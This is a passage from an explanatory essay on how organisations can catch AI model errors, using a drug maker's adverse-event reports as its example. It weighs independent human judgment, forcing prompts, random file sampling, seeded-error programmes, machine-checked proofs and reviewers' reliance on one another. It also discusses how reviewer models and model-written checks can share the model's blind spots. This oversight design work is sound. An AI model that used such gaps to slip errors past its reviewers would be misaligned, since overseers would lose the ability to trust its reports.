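A better procedure sends every disagreement to a second physician, who sees both answers without knowing which came from the model. In the earlier invented example, judging first would cut the share of cases that both the model and the physician get wrong from 6% to 3%. But about 18 cases in 100 would go to the second physician, mostly because physicians working alone also make mistakes on cases that the model gets right. Catching three more errors per 100 cases would therefore take a lot of extra work, and a company might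 use the procedure only for deaths and serious injuries.

Answering first also takes longer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who followed the instruction to answer before seeing the AI's analysis spent 723 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw it first. The increase would be larger for the drug maker's physician, who now signs most reports within 40 seconds and would have to read a letter that takes four minutes.

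The clinicians who answered first also scored 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI in this trial was usually right, so following it generally improved scores. After these clinicians saw its analysis, their scores on these questions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A company that keeps the first answers can examine cases like those 12, in which the AI's analysis led someone to a worse answer.

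Judging first can also fail if the physician has already learned to make the model's errors. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had students classify images of tissue for an invented disease. The simulated AI was right on 50 of 60 images and wrong on the other ten, which shared a particular mix of light and dark cells. Students with the AI misclassified 2.21 of those ten on average, compared with 0.69 for students without it. In a further experiment, people who had worked with the AI kept making its errors after it was removed. These were beginners learning an artificial task, and an experienced physician has more knowledge to rely on. But if a company introduces judging first after two years of using a model, the physician may already make some of the model's errors on her own.

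A confident physician might also keep a wrong answer when the model has the right one. In a small analysis of 27 people in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the odds of switching to the AI's answer were 42% lower for each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale. The analysis accounted for whether each answer was right. A second physician protects against this too, as long as the first one's confidence doesn't decide which disagreements the second one sees.

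None of this helps with omissions unless the physician forms her opinion from the hospital letter, rather than from the model's page with the conclusion removed.

### Prompts that force reflection

Hiding the answer is one of several designs called cognitive forcing, which interrupt people before they can accept a suggestion automatically. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, suggested an answer and explained it. Under the three designs, people had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

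| | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI suggestion with an explanation | 8% | 56% |
| AI suggestion with a forcing design | 27% | 57% |

Forcing restored a little under half of people's lost ability to catch the AI's errors. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that people also followed fewer of the AI's correct suggestions. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to a 30-second wait. The wait would take less effort, but the physician could spend it on something other than the case.

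Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, and they did particularly badly with people who don't enjoy demanding mental work. Buçinca and colleagues had found a similar difference on their full task, which also involved choosing a replacement ingredient, but hardly any in how well people spotted the ingredient the AI had missed.

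The wording of a prompt may matter more than the interruption it causes. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some people were prompted to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and others to consider what would happen if a step changed. People with the assumptions prompt accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than people with the what-if prompt, but neither group differed significantly from people who had no prompt. Giving people both prompts didn't help.

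A second analysis by Ghosh and colleagues, adjusted for differences between people and tasks, appears to show that the assumptions prompt made people less accurate. It reverses the order of all four groups and, contrary to the unadjusted results, makes the tasks with errors look easier than those without. Coding right answers as wrong in the second analysis would produce this pattern. Until someone settles this, the experiment only weakly supports either prompt.

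Prompts are easy to add, and a specific one could help in the liver case. The question "This report assumes that the patient was still drinking. Where does the letter state that?" would send the physician to page four. But someone has to know which assumption to ask about. In the experiment, GPT-4o wrote both the plans and the questions about their assumptions. If the drug maker's model also wrote the questions, they might never cover a fact the model had missed.

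Staff opinion is a poor guide to which design works. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, participants did worse when the AI was wrong if they used designs they liked and trusted more. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, participants found the what-if prompt more helpful but missed more errors with it. The drug maker should choose a prompt by testing it on real past errors, and assume until then that it adds no protection. It should repeat the test after a few months, when answering the prompt may have become a habit.

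### Reading a random sample of source documents

If 5% of reports are faulty, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty report. The chance that a single report is sound is 0.95, so the chance that all 59 are sound is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. For a share f of faulty reports, the sample needs to be at least

n = log 0.05 / log(1 − f)

The reader needs 29 reports if 10% are faulty and 299 if 1% are, assuming she recognises every fault. If 5% are faulty and she recognises only 80% of the faults, she needs 74 reports instead of 59.

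The company also has to decide where in the process to take the sample. Suppose 5% of the model's drafts contain an error, and 10.1% of those errors get past all four checks. About 0.5% of the final reports are then faulty, so the company would have to sample about 600 final reports to have the same chance of finding a faulty one as it would with 59 drafts. The 59 drafts are likely to show what kind of mistakes the model makes, but not how well the checks catch them. To learn that, the company can follow each faulty draft through the checks, though the sample would contain only about three.

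A sample like this helps because its reader uses different evidence from everyone else. To keep the evidence different, someone outside the safety department should draw the cases at random and give the reader the complete hospital file without the model's page. The department itself would tend to pick tidy cases. Reading 59 files at 20 minutes each takes about 20 hours.

Finding one fault in 59 reports doesn't establish how common faults are, since the true share could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 9%. It matters more whether the company traces the fault to its cause, such as the line about alcohol in the coding manual, and then searches other reports for the same mistake. If the company corrects only the sampled reports, it loses most of the sample's value.

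Software could make each reading quicker. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, built a prototype for lawyers, whose witness transcripts averaged about 3,760 lines. A model extracts facts from the transcript, each with its page and line numbers, and the screen shows which facts the summary covers fully, partly or not at all. This is better than citations alone because the reader can see omissions. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies of 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking an answer took less effort than doing the task. Quick access to the right line could therefore matter a great deal.

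But the list of facts also comes from a model. A fact that it overlooks is missing from both the summary and the list of omissions, and the reader may feel more certain that nothing was left out. The prototype used two models from the same developer for the summary and the comparison. Farzi and colleagues report no test with users, so nobody yet knows how many omissions a lawyer would catch with the tool. The drug maker could use such a tool for everyday review but should not use it on the random sample, because that check would then depend on a model too.

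### Standing programmes of seeded errors

Planting errors once gives the drug maker a measurement, but planting them every week also changes how people work, because they know the next report could contain one. Airport security has done this for more than twenty years. Software called threat image projection inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of real passengers' bags. A screener who spots one presses a button and sees a message that the threat was fictional. A screener who misses one sees a message that they missed it. The software records each result, so a supervisor can see which kinds of threat each screener misses.

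The programme addresses the rarity of real errors, which is a problem for every late check. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Planted threats make targets less rare and give the screener immediate feedback, which real bags seldom provide.

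The drug maker could copy most of this. Suppose its physician reads 2,000 reports a month and a tester plants an error in one of every 50, or 40 a month. If she misses 30% of them, the margin of error on one month's figure is about plus or minus 14 percentage points, which is too wide to act on. After a year it is about 4 points. If some of the reports with planted errors also go on to the auditor, the company learns how often he and the physician miss the same error, although he would have to read more reports than he does now.

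The company must remove every seeded report before it reaches the regulator. In an airport, the fictional gun exists only on the screen, but a false safety report could end up in a national database and distort the count of reports about a drug. The software should therefore keep the true report and restore it automatically. The regulator would need to run its own programme to test its staff, since no company should send it false reports.

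Reviewers can also learn to spot seeded errors without getting better at finding real ones. Screeners may learn to recognise a picture they have seen before, or the slightly unnatural look of an object pasted into a bag. A physician might learn that planted errors usually involve dates, and her score would improve while she went on missing false conclusions like the one in the liver case. The tester needs to keep adding errors from real cases and to compare the physician's score on new kinds of error with her score on familiar ones.

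A programme like this also tests only the step in which it plants the errors. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried banned items through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although screeners had been working with projected images for years. The undercover tests covered the whole checkpoint, including passenger searches, so they don't measure how well screeners read X-rays, but they show why an organisation also needs occasional tests of the entire process. The drug maker could put an altered hospital letter in at the start, without telling anyone downstream, and see whether the error is still there at the end.

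### Checks of a different kind

The changes so far help people read better. Some checks don't require reading at all, such as running a program, measuring an outcome or having a computer verify a proof. These checks can still fail, but rarely because an argument was well written or a familiar explanation came first.

Machine-checked proof is the clearest example. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A person reading one line per second, without breaks, would need more than six months to finish it. Lean's small core program tests only whether each step follows from fixed rules of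 logic, so it rejects a mistake however plausible it looks.

The Lean community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes further computer checks that confirmed the result, along with a 76,000-line version released five days after the first. Repeating the check on different computers guards against a faulty installation or an altered file, and it takes little effort compared with having more mathematicians read the proof.

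A checker of this kind establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that it is the statement people had in mind. The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from a known series of exceptions, all the points where a function called the zeta function equals zero have real part ½. Suppose someone mistakenly wrote a formal version that covered only points with real part greater than 1. The function has no zeros there, so the statement would be true and easy to prove. Lean would accept the proof, but the proof wouldn't show whether the hypothesis is true.

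Mathematicians therefore have to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, and confirm that the proof assumes no extra axioms. This is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement is short and many people know exactly what it should mean. But the formal specification of a large program can run to thousands of lines, and a model may have written it. If the same model also wrote the program and misunderstood the task in the same way both times, a valid proof that the two match would not reveal the error.

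The claim "the drug probably caused this injury" can't be fully stated in formal terms, but measurements can settle some of the facts behind it. In the liver case, one could test the patient's blood for phosphatidylethanol, which forms there only after a person drinks alcohol and usually remains detectable for two to four weeks. A negative result would contradict a report that assumes the patient is still drinking, regardless of which page of the letter the model had read. It wouldn't prove that the drug was responsible, since years of earlier drinking might already have damaged the liver. The test also can't help if nobody took a blood sample in time.

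Measured outcomes are hard to dispute, but they often arrive late or exist for only some cases. A company that judges its model only by patients who had follow-up tests may learn little about the patients who went home and never returned.

### When accuracy is worth more than difference

A measurement that is available for few patients can still reduce missed errors more than another careful reader would. Suppose a test like the blood test is available for 30% of errors and exposes 90% of those, so it misses 73% of all errors. A fifth reader of the model's page who misses 20% of the errors she could catch misses 27% overall. But if the test's misses are independent of the other checks' misses, the test lowers the joint miss rate from 10.1% to 7.4%, while the reader lowers it only to 9.2%. Most of the errors that get past the other checks involve facts missing from the page, so she can't catch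 them.

When the shared cause is rare, however, making a check more accurate helps more than giving it different evidence. The auditor could either read the source documents with his present 20% miss rate, or keep reading the page and halve his miss rate to 10%. With the four checks above, the two options are equally good when the page omits the decisive fact for about 0.7% of errors. Halving the miss rate is better only when that share is lower, because most errors that get past everyone are then ones that each check could have caught.

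This explains why differences between checks matter more here than they did for pairs of models, where a more accurate reviewer often helped as much as one from another family. Those models all saw the same claims, so a reviewer from another family had no new evidence.

Arbuzov reaches a similar conclusion about panels of AI judges that choose the best of several equally good models. Even with a very large panel, the winner's score will be too high by an amount that depends on σ²ρ, where σ is the typical size of a judge's bias towards a particular model and ρ is the correlation between judges' biases. With σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, σ²ρ is 0.225. If a more varied group of judges lowers ρ to 0.5 but raises σ to 0.7, σ²ρ becomes 0.245 and the panel is slightly worse than before.

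### When reviewers count on one another

These calculations assume that a new check leaves the others unchanged. In practice, a physician who knows that an auditor will read her reports may read them less carefully, and the auditor may also be less careful because a physician has already signed them. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites could similarly reduce security, partly because each guard might leave a threat for someone else to deal with.

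In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch tested how an earlier check affected 42 people who searched images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the other half could see which defects a robot had already marked. Late in the task, the robot missed some defects. People working alone found about 4.2 of these on average, and people working with the robot found about 3.3. Both groups had searched about as much of each board, so the second group seems to have looked at defects without noticing them. A record of which pages a physician opened would not reveal such inattention.

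Lower effort alone rarely cancels the benefit of a second check. Suppose one physician working alone misses 30% of errors. If two physicians relax and each independently misses 45%, together they miss 20%. Each would have to miss more than 55% before the pair did worse than the one careful physician. The danger is greater when people also change what they read. Suppose the auditor has started reading the source documents, which lowers the joint miss rate to 2.9%. The company then adds a fifth reader of the model's page, and the reassured auditor goes back to reading that page instead of the source documents. The joint miss rate rises to 9.2% despite the extra reader.

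An organisation can build this reliance into its procedures even if no one is lazy. Under the FRC's guidance, auditors can review a tool's output less extensively if the tool did well in testing. In the guidance's example about board minutes, the firm also tolerates more faults in testing because an auditor will read the minutes afterwards. Each decision is reasonable if the other safeguard works as planned, and under the guidance firms should consider the two together. But if different teams set the two standards and later revise them separately, each team could relax its own standard because it trusts the other's.

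The company can protect itself by setting a maximum miss rate for each check on its own and testing it with deliberately planted errors. When it adds a check, it should measure the old ones again after a month or two. It can also send a random share of reports to a second reviewer without telling the first reviewer which ones. She may still relax a little, but less than if she knew that every report would be reviewed again.

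### An order of priority for a small budget

A company that can't afford every change should start with the ones that add new evidence, and pay for more readers last:

1. Take the errors that came to light through later diagnoses or complaints, and find out how often the model's page lacked the fact that would have exposed them. This takes a few days, and the answer determines whether different evidence or greater accuracy is worth more. Moving self-review to a fresh session costs almost nothing, so the company can do that at the same time.
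2. Give the source documents to a person who sees every report, and have her record a conclusion before she sees the model's. If she can't do this for all reports, she should start with deaths and serious injuries.
3. Have somebody outside the department read a random sample of complete files.
4. Add a calculation, database lookup or laboratory test wherever one can settle a fact that the model often gets wrong.
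5. Run a continuous programme of seeded errors once there are enough real past errors to copy.
6. Buy additional reviewer models or add another signature only if a test shows that they catch errors the existing checks miss.

Step 4 moves up to second if a reliable test already exists, as it does for much code. Reflection prompts are easy enough to try at any point.

Suppose the drug maker can spare 40 hours of physicians' time a month, and 300 of its 2,000 monthly reports concern deaths or serious injuries. Reading the hospital letters for those 300, at four minutes each, takes 20 hours. The other 20 hours are enough to review a random sample of 59 complete files, at about 20 minutes each. If 5% of the model's drafts are faulty, the first month's sample will probably include at least one. If the company samples final reports instead, and only 0.5% of those are faulty, it will need about ten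 months of samples to have the same chance of catching one.
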